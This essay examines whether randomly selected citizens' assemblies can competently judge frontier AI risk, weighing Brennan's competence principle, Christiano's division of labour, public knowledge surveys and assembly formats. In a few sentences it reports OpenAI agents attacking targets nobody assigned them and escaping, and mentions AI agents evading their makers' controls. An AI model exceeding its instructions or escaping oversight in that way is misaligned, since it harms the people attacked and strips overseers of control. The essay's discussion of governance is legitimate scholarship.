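# Whether lay citizens can competently deliberate about frontier AI risk

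## The question and what counts as competence

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lot to resemble a population, who spend several days or months learning about a public question, discussing it and writing recommendations. Governments have used assemblies on subjects from abortion to urban planning. *AI governance*, a page by DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes assemblies, reports that the OECD had counted almost 600 by November 2021. Some political theorists now want to use them on the most powerful AI systems, whose development a few companies and governments currently control. This raises the question of whether people with no technical training can learn enough, and judge well enough, for their conclusions to deserve weight.

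In September 2026 the proposal gained a specific target, the speed of AI development. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called on his industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, which could outpace anyone's ability to understand them. And a swarm of OpenAI's software agents had attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack, in an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Amodei wanted outside evaluators working inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed about the pace and matched the pledge on evaluators, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are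 Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. President Trump dismissed the warnings as exaggerated (Eunews, *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road*, 2026).

Amodei also wrote that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", and that a slower pace would leave more time for public deliberation. Eleven days later, Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, proposed a way to give society that say in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026). They start with why the companies cannot simply agree to slow down, and compare the situation to a stag hunt, a story from Rousseau that game theorists have adopted. Hunters who stay together bring down a stag and eat for days, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare, a poor but certain meal, and then the stag escapes. Every hunter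 would rather have the stag, and takes the hare only after losing faith in the others. In their analogy, the stag is a pace slow enough to make AI safe, and the hare is the temporary lead that a company or country gains by racing on alone.

If that is the right model, the players need assurance more than a world authority to coerce them. Landemore and Tang think assurance requires verification and a witness whom every side believes. Evaluators could supply the verification, but a rival government has little reason to trust evaluators whom the companies engage and who apply risk thresholds the companies wrote. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments. Landemore had been arguing along these lines since 2023, when Landemore, Sorota and Tang made the case for random selection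 in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern the AI revolution*.

The competence objection is that lay people cannot judge frontier AI risk well enough for their judgment to guide decisions. On this view, frontier AI is too technical for people picked by lottery, and it changes faster than they could be briefed. The worst harms in dispute have also never happened, so people have little experience to which they could apply common sense.

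### Frontier AI and its risks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and those soon to follow. Unlike programs built for one job, such as reading X-rays, the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write text and computer code, answer questions in most fields, and increasingly act as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A frontier model of 2023 is an ordinary one by 2026, so a panel's briefing on particular models will be out of date fairly soon.

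Frontier AI risk is the chance of severe harm from frontier models, through misuse, accident or loss of human control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) is the closest thing to an agreed account of the dangers. Over 100 experts contributed to it, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated advisers. According to ASIS International's *2026 international safety report*, it divides the risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. Misuse means deliberately using a model to do harm, for instance to break into a hospital's computers or to get help with a biological weapon. Malfunctions include ordinary unreliability, such as invented facts, faulty code or bad medical advice, which becomes more serious when an agent acts before a person can step in. They also include loss of control, where a system pursues something its makers did not intend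 and they cannot easily stop it. Systemic risks are broader effects on society; IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions* mentions labour markets and human autonomy. Most disputes about lay competence concern misuse and loss of control, because few people doubt that a citizen can have a sensible opinion about jobs.

Even specialists are unsure how large these dangers are. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) reports that they called the technology's overall trajectory "deeply uncertain". Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* explains, for example, that nobody knows how much a model's knowledge of biological and chemical weapons raises the real danger, since making them involves practical obstacles that information alone does not remove.

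### From the lottery to the report

A citizens' assembly is one kind of mini-public, which is a group of citizens chosen by lot to resemble a population. Members learn about an issue, discuss it and give a judgment. Organisers usually begin by inviting several thousand randomly chosen households, most of which decline. They then hold a second lottery among those who accept, weighted so that the group matches the population in age, sex, region, education and sometimes opinion on the subject. They commonly pay members, since busy and poor people would otherwise drop out.

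In the learning phase that follows, members read briefings, hear talks by specialists and interest groups, and question the speakers. An advisory board, ideally one that includes people who disagree with each other, checks the material for balance. Trained facilitators run discussions at small tables, and members change tables so that no clique forms. In the last phase, members draft, amend and vote on recommendations, then send a report to the body that commissioned the work. Two weak points matter for competence. Whoever picks the speakers has a good deal of influence over what members can conclude, and the people who accept an invitation may be more curious or more confident than those who decline.

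The formats differ mainly in what they produce. A citizens' assembly writes recommendations. France's climate convention, for example, brought together 150 people over seven weekends and produced 149 proposals, according to *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, a blog post in favour of such bodies. A deliberative poll, a format devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, measures changes in opinion and produces no joint text. Researchers survey a random sample, bring its members together for balanced briefing, small-group discussion and questions to experts, then repeat the survey. A control group of comparable people answers both surveys without deliberating, which shows how much opinion would have changed anyway. Meta used a version of this with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab in 2022, when nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries discussed harassment in virtual reality. Landemore,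 in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, presents the project as a preview of what is possible for AI.

A consensus conference, a Danish format from the 1980s, is much smaller. A lay panel of perhaps a dozen people prepares over a couple of weekends, chooses its own questions for experts, hears the answers in public and writes a joint report on a technology. Organisers have often chosen the panel from volunteers and balanced it afterwards, so selection is less strictly by lottery than in the other two formats.

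All three differ from an ordinary opinion poll, which records what people think before anyone has briefed them. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The pollsters worded their questions differently, which may explain part of that spread. A government can learn from such polls that people are worried, but very little about which limit they would choose after hearing the drawbacks of each. The polls are therefore weak evidence for or against competence.

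### Five things "competent" can mean

Much of the argument about lay competence is confused because the two sides mean different abilities by "competence." The word can refer to at least five, and a person can have one without the others.

When sceptics question lay citizens' competence, they usually mean the ability to understand the material. For example, members might be asked what happens when AI systems help to build their successors, and why that might make progress harder to control. To answer, they need to grasp that faster research produces better models, which speed up research again, and to know which parts of that loop exist today and which are forecasts. They can do this without being able to train a model.

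How well a group reasons depends on its discussion, so twelve people who each understood the briefing could still reason badly together. For example, a group might discuss whether American companies should slow down if Chinese companies might not. Amodei thinks that democratic countries can slow only as far as their lead allows; Landemore and Tang reply that fear of China is the best excuse for the American race. The group handles this question well if members give reasons, answer the objections actually put to them, and change their minds because of an argument rather than because the most educated person at the table has spoken.

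Competence also includes telling good expert testimony from bad, as lay people routinely do with doctors and mechanics. An assembly might have to decide whether to believe Amodei, who worries that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He knows the systems from the inside, but he also runs a company that has filed draft papers for a possible share offering, and he acknowledges that people have accused him of hype and of seeking rules that suit his firm. Members cannot check his claim directly, but they can ask whether specialists without a stake agree with him, what he has predicted before, and what he would expect to see if he were wrong.

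Estimating probabilities accurately is harder and more specialised. One example is the chance that an AI system will cause more than a hundred billion dollars of damage by the end of 2028. A forecaster is accurate if about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance happen, and if they give high chances to events that occur and low chances to events that do not. According to Prospect's *Politicians have got no hope when it comes to AI* (2026), some of AI's creators put the chance of it wiping out humanity within a decade at 10%. Such an estimate is almost impossible to score for accuracy, whether it comes from an expert or a lay citizen.

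Making a considered value judgment means deciding what matters and how much, after hearing the facts and the people who disagree. Amodei's essay contains a good example. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He also believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. If both beliefs are true, a society has to decide how many patients it may let die waiting in order to reduce the chance of catastrophe by a given amount. This is a question about acceptable risk, the level of risk a society is willing to bear for a given benefit, and expertise in computer science does not settle it. The judgment still depends on facts, because someone who wrongly thinks delay does no harm will find the question too easy.

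Some of these abilities are much easier to test than others. Researchers can measure understanding with a quiz before and after deliberation, have trained coders rate the reasoning in a transcript, and score forecasts once events have happened. Value judgments can't be scored as right or wrong, so researchers can check only whether people reached them with accurate information and can explain them. Higher quiz scores therefore do little to show that participants could forecast a disaster, and poor forecasting is no reason to distrust their views on acceptable risk.

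It also matters whether citizens are compared with AI researchers or with the legislators who would otherwise decide. A writer in Prospect recalls the American senator who asked Mark Zuckerberg how Facebook could survive without charging its users, and reports asking ChatGPT how many of Britain's 650 MPs had the expertise to question AI companies, to which it named one. A chatbot's guess is poor evidence, but most legislators are plainly lay people on this subject, with advisers and limited time. An assembly might be much less competent than an AI researcher and still do no worse than a legislative committee.

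Competence is also separate from the right to a say. Adults can vote without passing an exam, and Landemore's case rests partly on the claim that people are owed a part in deciding what AI is for, because it will disrupt their lives. That argument would hold even if assemblies were proven to forecast badly. Nor would competence alone give a panel authority over anyone. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, planned to tell a parliamentary committee in November 2026 that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments", according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight 'huge risks' of frontier AI* (2026), and someone who thinks highly of citizens' assemblies could still agree with him. Other critics, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics*, would rather study enduring democratic publics than temporary panels. Testing what participants learn could not resolve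 these disputes about authority and democratic theory.

### Three positions

One position is that experts should decide. People seldom say this outright, and it shows more often in who gets invited. When Altman and the psychologist Gary Marcus testified to Congress in 2023, both asked for an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration, and Marcus wanted scientists to test new models before release, as Landemore and colleagues noted at the time. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers called on "economists, policymakers and technology leaders" to act; Landemore complained that society appears in their statement only as a beneficiary. The assumption in both cases is that the work is technical and belongs to people trained for it, though neither includes an argument that citizens are incompetent.

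The division-of-labour view gives experts the job of estimating what will happen and citizens the job of deciding what is acceptable. Similarly, Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, has the public set values and priorities and experts turn them into something technically feasible. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, applies the idea to emergencies, with an assembly setting limits in advance so that officials can act quickly within them. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes that a hundred randomly selected Americans spend three months learning about AI and then choose three "constitutions", which set out how a model should behave, from a pool that others had drafted and a government testing centre had analysed.

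Others hold that citizens add knowledge that experts lack, because a varied group notices things a uniform one would miss, including how a technology behaves in workplaces and families. Landemore cites a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project gathered principles from about 1,000 Americans and used them to train a model. In some areas its outputs were less biased than those of a model trained on the company's own principles, and she concludes that public input can make a model better as well as more legitimate. The result is encouraging, but many people have encountered bias in a chatbot's answers and few have experienced loss of control, so it may not extend to that risk.

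Evidence bears on several of the disagreements between these camps, including how much ordinary people can learn in a few weekends and whether a panel that has heard experts weighs what they said or just repeats it. Lay panels have already judged gene technology and other contested inventions, so there is a record to examine, but defenders of expert decision can answer that frontier AI is different because its gravest harms are still speculative. The camps also dispute how accurate the experts are. If AI specialists forecast AI's dangers no better than well-briefed outsiders do, the case for leaving the matter to them is much weaker, and the division-of-labour view, which relies on them for the facts, is somewhat weaker too.

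That view also requires facts and values to be separate enough for one group to handle the facts and another the values. But an expert who picks which harms to measure has already made a choice about what matters.

Speed is a problem even for a panel that meets every other standard. The French climate convention's seven weekends ran from October 2019 to June 2020, longer than the six months at the low end of Amodei's range of six to twelve. Landemore shares this worry, so her August 2026 plan starts with a fast online consultation and leaves the assemblies for later.

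## The case that frontier AI risk is beyond lay judgment

People raise the competence objection in passing more often than they argue for it in detail. In 2026 the journalist Rikki Schlott moderated a debate between Oren Etzioni, an AI entrepreneur and professor at the University of Washington, and Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who thinks AI could end in catastrophe. She asked how to turn popular worry about AI into good policy. Etzioni replied that he was "terrified of what the democratic process does", especially when it regulates "something that we don't understand" out of fear stoked by cynical people. He said he wanted "good solutions, not popular ones".

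He does not think governments should leave the companies alone. In *Etzioni on AI* (Etzioni, 2026), his own account of the debate, he and Tegmark agree that corporate self-regulation won't work. His targets were politicians and the people who frighten voters, and his answer to Schlott did not mention citizens' assemblies. To count against an assembly, his worry has to become an argument about what briefed lay people can and cannot do. That argument takes four premises:

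1. Sound decisions about frontier AI risk require technical understanding of the systems and of how they fail.
2. A few days of briefing cannot give lay people that understanding.
3. Mistakes about frontier AI may be irreversible, so nobody can count on correcting a bad decision later.
4. People who lack the understanding that a decision requires should not guide it when the stakes are high and others must live with the result.

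If all four claims are true, lay judgment should not guide decisions about frontier AI risk. Much of the support for this argument comes from older writing about voters and public opinion, which did not consider AI or citizens' assemblies. The argument's strength therefore depends partly on how much of that writing applies to a small panel that has heard the evidence.

### A right to competent decisions

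The philosopher Jason Brennan is the best-known defender of the moral premise that people without the necessary understanding should not guide high-stakes decisions. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Brennan (2011) argues that nobody should have to be operated on by an incompetent surgeon or sail with an incompetent captain, and that for the same reason nobody should have to obey rulers whom incompetent voters chose. Under his competence principle, it is unjust to use force to take away people's life, liberty or property, or to change their prospects significantly, as a result of a decision that an incompetent body made or that a competent body made incompetently.

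Brennan's principle concerns how people reach a decision, not whether the decision is right. He imagines a jury that ignores the trial and convicts anyway. Its verdict has no authority over the defendant even if he is guilty. Similarly, a doctor who lets a witchdoctor choose a drug by reading alphabet soup has done wrong even if the drug happens to work. Suppose a government forbids the training of AI models above a certain size on the recommendation of an assembly whose members misunderstood how size relates to danger. On Brennan's principle, the government would have wronged the people it binds even if the limit happened to be a good one.

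Brennan also applies the principle to each decision separately. A defendant convicted by a careless jury can reasonably reply that the good work of other juries does not help him. Defenders of assemblies therefore cannot satisfy Brennan just by pointing to a good record on other subjects. They would have to show that the particular panel understood the question before it.

Brennan (2016) later expanded the argument into a book, *Against democracy*, which proposes that societies experiment with epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, and compares the right to competent government with a defendant's right to a fair trial. The philosopher Nick Munn quotes another wording of the principle, in which decisions by an incompetent body are only "presumed" to be unjust. This is a weaker claim, since a presumption can be rebutted.

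### What the public knows about AI

Surveys of the public's knowledge of AI are rarer than surveys of its opinions, and many ask only whether people have heard of it.

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports on a February survey of 5,119 American adults. Of these, 96% had heard or read at least a little about AI, and 48% had heard a lot, up from 26% in 2022. When asked which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI, 29% named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction. About half did not use chatbots.

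Tests of knowledge give lower figures. In April 2026 YouGov (2026) asked 1,000 Americans what the letters LLM stand for, without looking it up. Only 34% chose "large language model", the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, and 48% were not sure. The share who chose correctly was 41% among daily users, 60% among Generation Z and 18% among baby boomers. *U.S. Adults Fail AI 101* covers an older quiz in which just 16% of 1,547 adults answered at least 12 of 20 true-or-false questions about AI correctly. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, concluded from its own survey that the public's knowledge is "broad, but not deep".

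Knowing the abbreviation LLM is a poor measure of understanding, since a person may know how chatbots go wrong without it. Still, someone who has never heard the term would probably struggle to follow an argument, without help, about whether an AI agent could evade its makers' controls, so the objector is right about lay citizens' starting knowledge.

Opinions about AI regulation are widespread. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July. A quarter had heard little or nothing about AI, but only 1% were unsure whether the government had regulated it too little, too much or about right, and 68% said too little. In the spring, however, 33% told the same researchers they were not sure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead. The first result alone looks like the ill-informed confidence that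 Brennan complains of, but together the results suggest that people hold firm views about the general direction and admit ignorance on specific questions, which is fairly reasonable.

### Why voters and panels differ

In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), the economist Anthony Downs gave the standard explanation of why voters know so little. Learning about politics takes time, and a single vote almost never decides an election, so a sensible person may choose to stay ignorant, which economists call rational ignorance. Brennan relies on the same idea and adds that, because a single vote matters so little, voters also have an incentive to be careless.

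Learning about AI policy is worthwhile for a voter if *p* × *B* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance that their vote settles the outcome, *B* is the value to them of the better outcome, and *C* is the cost of learning enough to recognise it. Suppose the better policy is worth $10,000 to someone and learning about it takes a weekend that they value at $200. In an electorate of 100 million, if every other voter is equally likely to vote either way, the chance of casting the deciding vote is about 1 in 12,500, so learning is worth about 80 cents. If opinion leans even slightly to one side, learning is worth practically nothing.

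On a panel of 101 people, under the same assumption, the chance of casting the deciding vote is about 8%, and learning is worth about $800. Someone who sensibly ignored the subject as a voter therefore has a good reason to study it as a panel member. Panel members can also change each other's votes through discussion, and their pay partly compensates them for studying. So the surveys mostly measure what people know when they have little reason to learn about the subject, and Brennan's argument about voters doesn't apply directly to a small panel.

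But this result depends on the panel having real influence. If members expect the government to follow one recommendation in five, the $800 falls to $160 and studying is no longer worthwhile on these figures. An assembly that everybody expects to have no influence could recreate the problem it was meant to solve. More influence, however, may make members more selfish. In a footnote, Brennan cites experimental work suggesting that voters are altruistic but badly informed when their votes count for little, and better informed but more selfish when their votes count for a lot. On an AI panel, a member whose job is at risk or whose child has an incurable disease might study the briefing closely and then vote for whatever suits their family.

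Brennan's model of a body that can owe people competence is the jury, and American courts draw potential jurors at random before dismissing some for bias or certain kinds of incompetence. A briefed panel is much more like a jury than an electorate. Landemore notes in *Response to Brennan* that Brennan concedes deliberation among randomly selected citizens will be part of the solution. In the scheme she attributes to him, mini-publics write the questionnaires that determine how much weight each person's vote gets. She finds the scheme too elitist, but it still gives a lot of responsibility to people whom the competence objection would rule out.

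The political theorist Claudio López-Guerra proposes an "enfranchisement lottery", in which a random draw removes the vote from most people, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Democracy and Disenfranchisement*. The few who keep their vote go through a "competence-building process" before voting, similar to Fishkin's deliberative polls. In *Democrats, Epistocrats, and the Enfranchisement Lottery* he defends the idea against democrats, who dislike taking away votes, and against epistocrats, who think there are better ways to get a competent electorate. A person can therefore accept nearly everything Brennan says about ignorant voters and still end up supporting something close to a citizens' assembly.

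One part of Jason Brennan's argument does apply to citizen panels. According to the publisher's summary of *Against Democracy*, political participation and democratic deliberation tend to make people "more irrational, biased, and mean". If that were true of facilitated discussion among a random sample, better incentives would not fix the problem. Experiments that measure learning and reasoning are the way to test this.

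### How much understanding a decision needs

Incentives motivate people to learn but do not make the material easier. The premise that sound decisions require technical understanding is plausible for some questions and much less so for others.

Suppose a government asks an assembly how much computing power a company may use to train a model before it must submit the model for safety testing. To choose this number well, members would have to know how computing power relates to dangerous abilities, how quickly that relation changes as training methods improve, and how easily a company could stay just below the limit. After three weekends, members would probably take the number from whichever expert impressed them. On this question the objector seems to be right, and an assembly adds little.

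Suppose the government asks whether outside evaluators should have to examine each model before a company can train a stronger one. Members need to know roughly what evaluators can detect, how long they take, how often they have missed something, and the downsides of a delay. Jurors in a murder trial similarly weigh DNA evidence without needing to know how to sequence DNA. Much depends on whether members can tell when a witness is overstating what a test can show.

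Brennan describes a voter, Sally, who knows nothing about the candidates except that her clever and reasonable sister supports one of them. He allows that this might be enough to make Sally a competent voter, which is one reason he gives why a voter exam could fail people who ought to pass. If he is right, a panel can be competent without much technical understanding, so long as it has good grounds for trusting its advisers. But clever advisers disagree about frontier AI, which makes it hard for a panel to know whom to trust.

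It is also uncertain whether anyone meets the standard. Amodei wrote in 2025, as quoted in Prospect, that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". If sound decisions required that kind of understanding, nobody could make one. The objector can answer that understanding comes in degrees, and that specialists at least know where their knowledge runs out. That is a fair answer, but it puts lay people some way below experts on a scale rather than setting a requirement they fail, so the objector then has to say how much understanding is enough.

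The claim about "a few days" also depends on the format. It applies fairly well to a deliberative poll, which may last a weekend. It is less convincing against France's climate convention, which met over seven weekends, and less still against the three months that Frazier proposes for his hundred Americans. The objection is better put in terms of the practical judgment that engineers acquire from years of watching systems fail, which no timetable can supply. A member can learn in an afternoon what a safety test is, but is unlikely to learn to recognize when a clean result is suspicious.

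### Irreversible mistakes and public fear

Much of the support for the irreversibility premise comes from people inside the industry. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in late 2026 that how humanity acts "over the next year" would greatly affect its future, and that people might lose control of systems that improve themselves. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* describes his message as a warning of a point of no return, and cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate that Congress has "maybe a year" to act.

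Even so, it is not obvious why irreversibility is a reason to defer to experts. In most fields specialists earn trust through feedback, because bridges collapse or patients die and the profession changes its methods. AI specialists have had no such feedback on the failure that matters most, which could be final the first time it happens, and the accuracy of their forecasts is an open question. Irreversibility is a reason to be careful about permitting things, whether experts or citizens decide. A government can lift an unnecessary pause, though it cannot bring back patients who died in the meantime or easily recover a lead over a rival, whereas nobody could undo a real loss of control.

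Many who distrust the public on AI think it is too frightened. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the general argument in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that people judge a danger by how easily an example comes to mind, that alarm spreads from person to person, and that discussion among people who already agree tends to make their views more extreme. Vivid catastrophes also lead people to neglect probability, which matters a good deal for speculative harms. Sunstein criticized the precautionary principle, the rule that governments should act against a possible harm before it is proved, because precautions usually carry risks of their own. He wanted governments to weigh costs and benefits on the evidence instead of simply acting on public fear.

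New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* makes a similar case about AI, warning that frightened democracies adopt emergency powers and later regret them. But an objector who thinks the fear is exaggerated can't rely much on irreversible catastrophe as a reason to exclude frightened people. Some of the fear is warranted if catastrophe is a serious possibility, and the irreversibility premise is much weaker if it isn't.

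The alarm about AI also differs from the standard example of public overreaction, in which lay people panic about something that specialists consider minor. As the New Humanist essay itself describes, the warnings about AI began with award-winning scientists and company chiefs and then spread to the public, while other specialists, such as Yann LeCun, dismiss them. A frightened lay person is therefore agreeing with one group of experts against another.

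Annenberg's surveys give Sunstein's worry limited support. Between spring and summer, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, while the share who had heard at least a moderate amount about AI stayed about the same. This suggests that opinion can shift substantially in four months without people feeling better informed. But the share expecting AI to be bad for the country barely changed, from 42% to 39%, so there was no general panic, and some people may have turned against data centres because they learned of plans for one nearby. The wish for regulation is also common among people familiar with AI. Among heavy users, 63% said the government had done too little, compared with 71% of those who had not used AI in the past month.

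Sunstein mostly describes opinion as it reaches governments through news, campaigns and conversation among like-minded people. A randomly selected panel that hears from both sides might remedy that, but if the organisers invite only one side, his point about like-minded groups applies to the panel too.

### Compared with whom

Even if a panel falls short of some ideal, those who now decide may too. Executives understand the systems but profit from them, and legislators have struggled with technical subjects before. Prospect points to two earlier failures of oversight. Few British MPs understood the financial derivatives that brought down the economy in 2008, and neither did regulators or the banks' own boards, because almost all the expertise was inside the firms. Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations about how much the intelligence agencies were collecting showed that most lawmakers in Britain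 and America had no real grasp of the practice.

Brennan applies his principle to politicians, ministers and bureaucrats as well as voters. It does not entitle AI researchers to rule. The philosopher David Estlund accuses defenders of expert rule of an "expert/boss fallacy", the inference that people who know better are entitled to command. Brennan replies that he claims only that incompetent people should not be bosses. His principle could therefore disqualify a bad panel, but anyone who wants experts to decide needs a further argument.

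Estlund also observes that a well-educated minority might share unnoticed biases, and Brennan accepts that a reasonable person could worry about this. AI researchers seem a clear case, since most of them chose to spend their careers building the thing whose risks are in question. Prospect recalls that the political scientist Robert Dahl considered the same issue in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985). Dahl called rule by a small, better-qualified group "guardianship" and rejected it, arguing that experts may lack good moral and political judgment and may not be disinterested. But he admitted that societies had already handed their nuclear decisions to such a group and that he could not see how they would get them back.

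Objectors have a serious answer to the comparison between lay citizens and legislators. A senator may know no more about AI than a randomly chosen nurse, but the senator has staff, years in office, and voters who can remove them. Landa and Pevnick (2019) develop this into a theory, arguing that a well-designed representative democracy is a defensible kind of epistocracy because its "treatment and selection mechanisms" produce unusually competent policymakers. Selection means that elections favour capable people, and treatment means, roughly, that the conditions of holding office make them more capable.

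Staff is the least convincing of these advantages, because a government can lend staff to anyone. The Nation's *Can We Save Democracy?* describes Landemore's proposed assemblies as already having experts and civil servants to support them. Legislators and citizen panels are more evenly matched on time. A legislator has years but spreads them over taxes, hospitals, roads and re-election, while a panel has a few weeks for one subject. But a legislator who sits on a technology committee for a decade can remember which company previously misled the committee, while a panel that disbands after its report cannot, unless a permanent body runs alongside it.

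Citizen panels are difficult to hold accountable, because members who make a careless recommendation go home and nobody can vote them out. The Nation's reviewer complains that Landemore's plan would disempower everyone who is not selected. This is partly a complaint about competence, since the threat of dismissal is supposed to make officials take care. But the threat works only if voters notice bad decisions, and an objector who argues that voters are rationally ignorant can hardly rely on them to supervise AI policy. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero argues in *The lottocracy* (2014) that elections make matters worse by pushing officials towards problems for which they can claim credit and away from longer-term ones, and that voter ignorance lets them get away with it. Officials get very little credit for preventing a catastrophe. Etzioni's fear that politicians will cynically manipulate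 AI regulation to get elected is also a complaint about officials whom voters can dismiss.

The U.S. public appears to trust itself more than Congress to make decisions about AI, but it trusts independent scientists more than either. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that 54% trust independent scientists to make these decisions, 47% the general public, 41% state governments and 36% Congress. Trust isn't competence, but the public's obvious bias in its own favour makes it more notable that it ranked scientists above itself.

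That ranking suggests that defenders of assemblies face a harder comparison with an expert agency than with Congress. An agency of the kind Altman and Marcus asked for in 2023 would have specialists on staff and a lasting institutional memory, and its staff would not need to win elections. It would plainly be a better choice than a panel for setting the computing threshold in the earlier example, though someone would still need to tell it how much risk to allow.

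## The case that the central questions are about values

Someone might trust a panel of lay people to judge how much danger is worth accepting for faster cures, but never to set a limit on computing power. Proponents of the division-of-labour view start from this difference. They accept much of the competence objection but argue that it applies only to the experts' share of the work.

The view depends on a distinction between facts and values. A factual claim describes how the world is or will be, so evidence can count for or against it. "A year's delay would make disaster less likely" is a factual claim, though a hard one to check. "Avoiding disaster matters more than getting new drugs a year sooner" is a value claim, and people who agree on all the relevant facts can still disagree about it.

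### Citizens choose the aims

The philosopher Thomas Christiano (2012), in *Rational deliberation among experts and citizens*, argues that citizens are "in the driver's seat" as long as they choose society's basic aims: the things people value for their own sake, the limits on what the state may do in pursuing them, and how much of one thing people would give up for another. Experts, officials and legislators then work out the means and the consequences. In his example of the minimum wage, economists determine whether a rise causes unemployment, and how much, while citizens decide how much unemployment to accept in return for higher pay.

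Christiano gives several reasons for having citizens choose society's aims and leaving the means to experts. People come to understand their values and interests through ordinary life, but few learn econometrics that way. People's backgrounds also influence which aims they favour more than which scientific theories they accept, so they lose more by being left out of choosing aims than by being left out of scientific questions. Christiano (2015), in *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State*, adds that some people may well be wiser than others about what matters, but modern societies have no public standard for identifying them, and an official ranking would favour some people's interests over others'.

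Christiano mostly has elections and political parties in mind. He notes that a mini-public contains a small version of the same division of labor and relies on the larger one, since people outside it have to produce the knowledge its members hear.

The difficulty is how people who don't understand the science can make decisions that respect it. Christiano calls a decision process "truth sensitive" if it does not disregard the best available science, and he thinks experts can secure this by acting as a filter. They rule out theories that have no serious support among specialists, and politicians may then rely on any theory that passes, even if they can't explain why it is better than its rivals. He thinks the filter is reliable only if the experts care about the aims of the people they advise, and if other people know enough to translate for the experts, as a policy analyst does between an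 economist and a journalist. Rival experts must also have reason to expose each other's errors, and those who get things wrong must lose reputation or influence.

Frontier AI meets these conditions unevenly. In a Brussels speech published in *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance*, Claudia Chwalisz of DemocracyNext points out that a handful of private firms hold most of the expertise. Because these firms compete, they have some reason to publicise each other's failures, but little reason to publicise a mistake they all make and profit from. Academics and government testers supply some of the missing criticism, though they often depend on the companies for access.

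Christiano has also conceded that citizens need to do more than choose aims. He originally thought it was enough for experts to actually pursue those aims, whether or not citizens could tell. The philosopher Snježana Prijić-Samaržija persuaded him that citizens also need reasonable grounds for confidence that experts are doing so, and a way to respond when those grounds fail. He thinks rival experts can provide this by raising the alarm, so citizens don't need to follow the science themselves. This makes independent experts even more important in AI.

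### Dividing the tasks for AI

The AI & Democracy Foundation's *AI is a complex, technical policy area. Shouldn't experts make the decisions?* (2026) gives much the same answer as Christiano. The foundation says organisers mostly use deliberation for normative or political decisions and try to keep technical questions out of an assembly's remit. Chwalisz similarly argues that experts can say what is possible, but public deliberation is needed to say what is desirable. The foundation admits that nobody can completely separate the two kinds of question, because most decisions about large AI systems affect who gets the benefits and who bears the burdens.

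The foundation also claims that randomly selected groups have a record of good decisions "even in highly technical domains", citing Sciencewise, a publicly funded British body. The case for a division of labour doesn't depend on a claim this strong. The foundation doesn't say what made those decisions good, so without other evidence the claim is only an advocate's assurance.

The August 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum about what assemblies should decide is more specific about where the line falls. Its author sorts the work of governing AI into four tasks:

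- **Setting values.** An assembly says what society cares about and how much risk it will bear. The author thinks assemblies are very well suited to this, and that their slowness helps.
- **Diagnosing an incident.** Specialists find out what went wrong. They need speed and narrow technical knowledge, and sharing the details with a large group could itself be dangerous.
- **Choosing an emergency response.** Officials act, but within bounds that an assembly drew up beforehand.
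- **Reviewing institutions.** An assembly judges afterwards whether officials kept to accepted rules.

In an incident like the attack by OpenAI's agents, engineers would trace how the agents got out and what they did. Officials might order a company to disconnect its models, if an assembly had already allowed them to do so for, say, 72 hours without a court order. Months later, an assembly would review whether they had stayed within that limit. This seems a sensible way to use slow assemblies in a fast-moving field. But the assembly would depend heavily on the engineers, because it could not judge whether a shutdown was justified without knowing how serious the incident looked at the time.

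The main example, the French climate convention, also fits the division less well than it first appears. It is meant to show that assemblies can apply values to collective objectives, but the government set the convention's emissions target, and the members wrote concrete policies to meet it. In Christiano's terms, the politicians chose the aim and the citizens chose the means, which is close to the reverse of what he recommends. Either the convention did work that belonged to experts, or citizens can do more of that work than the division allows.

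### One year's delay

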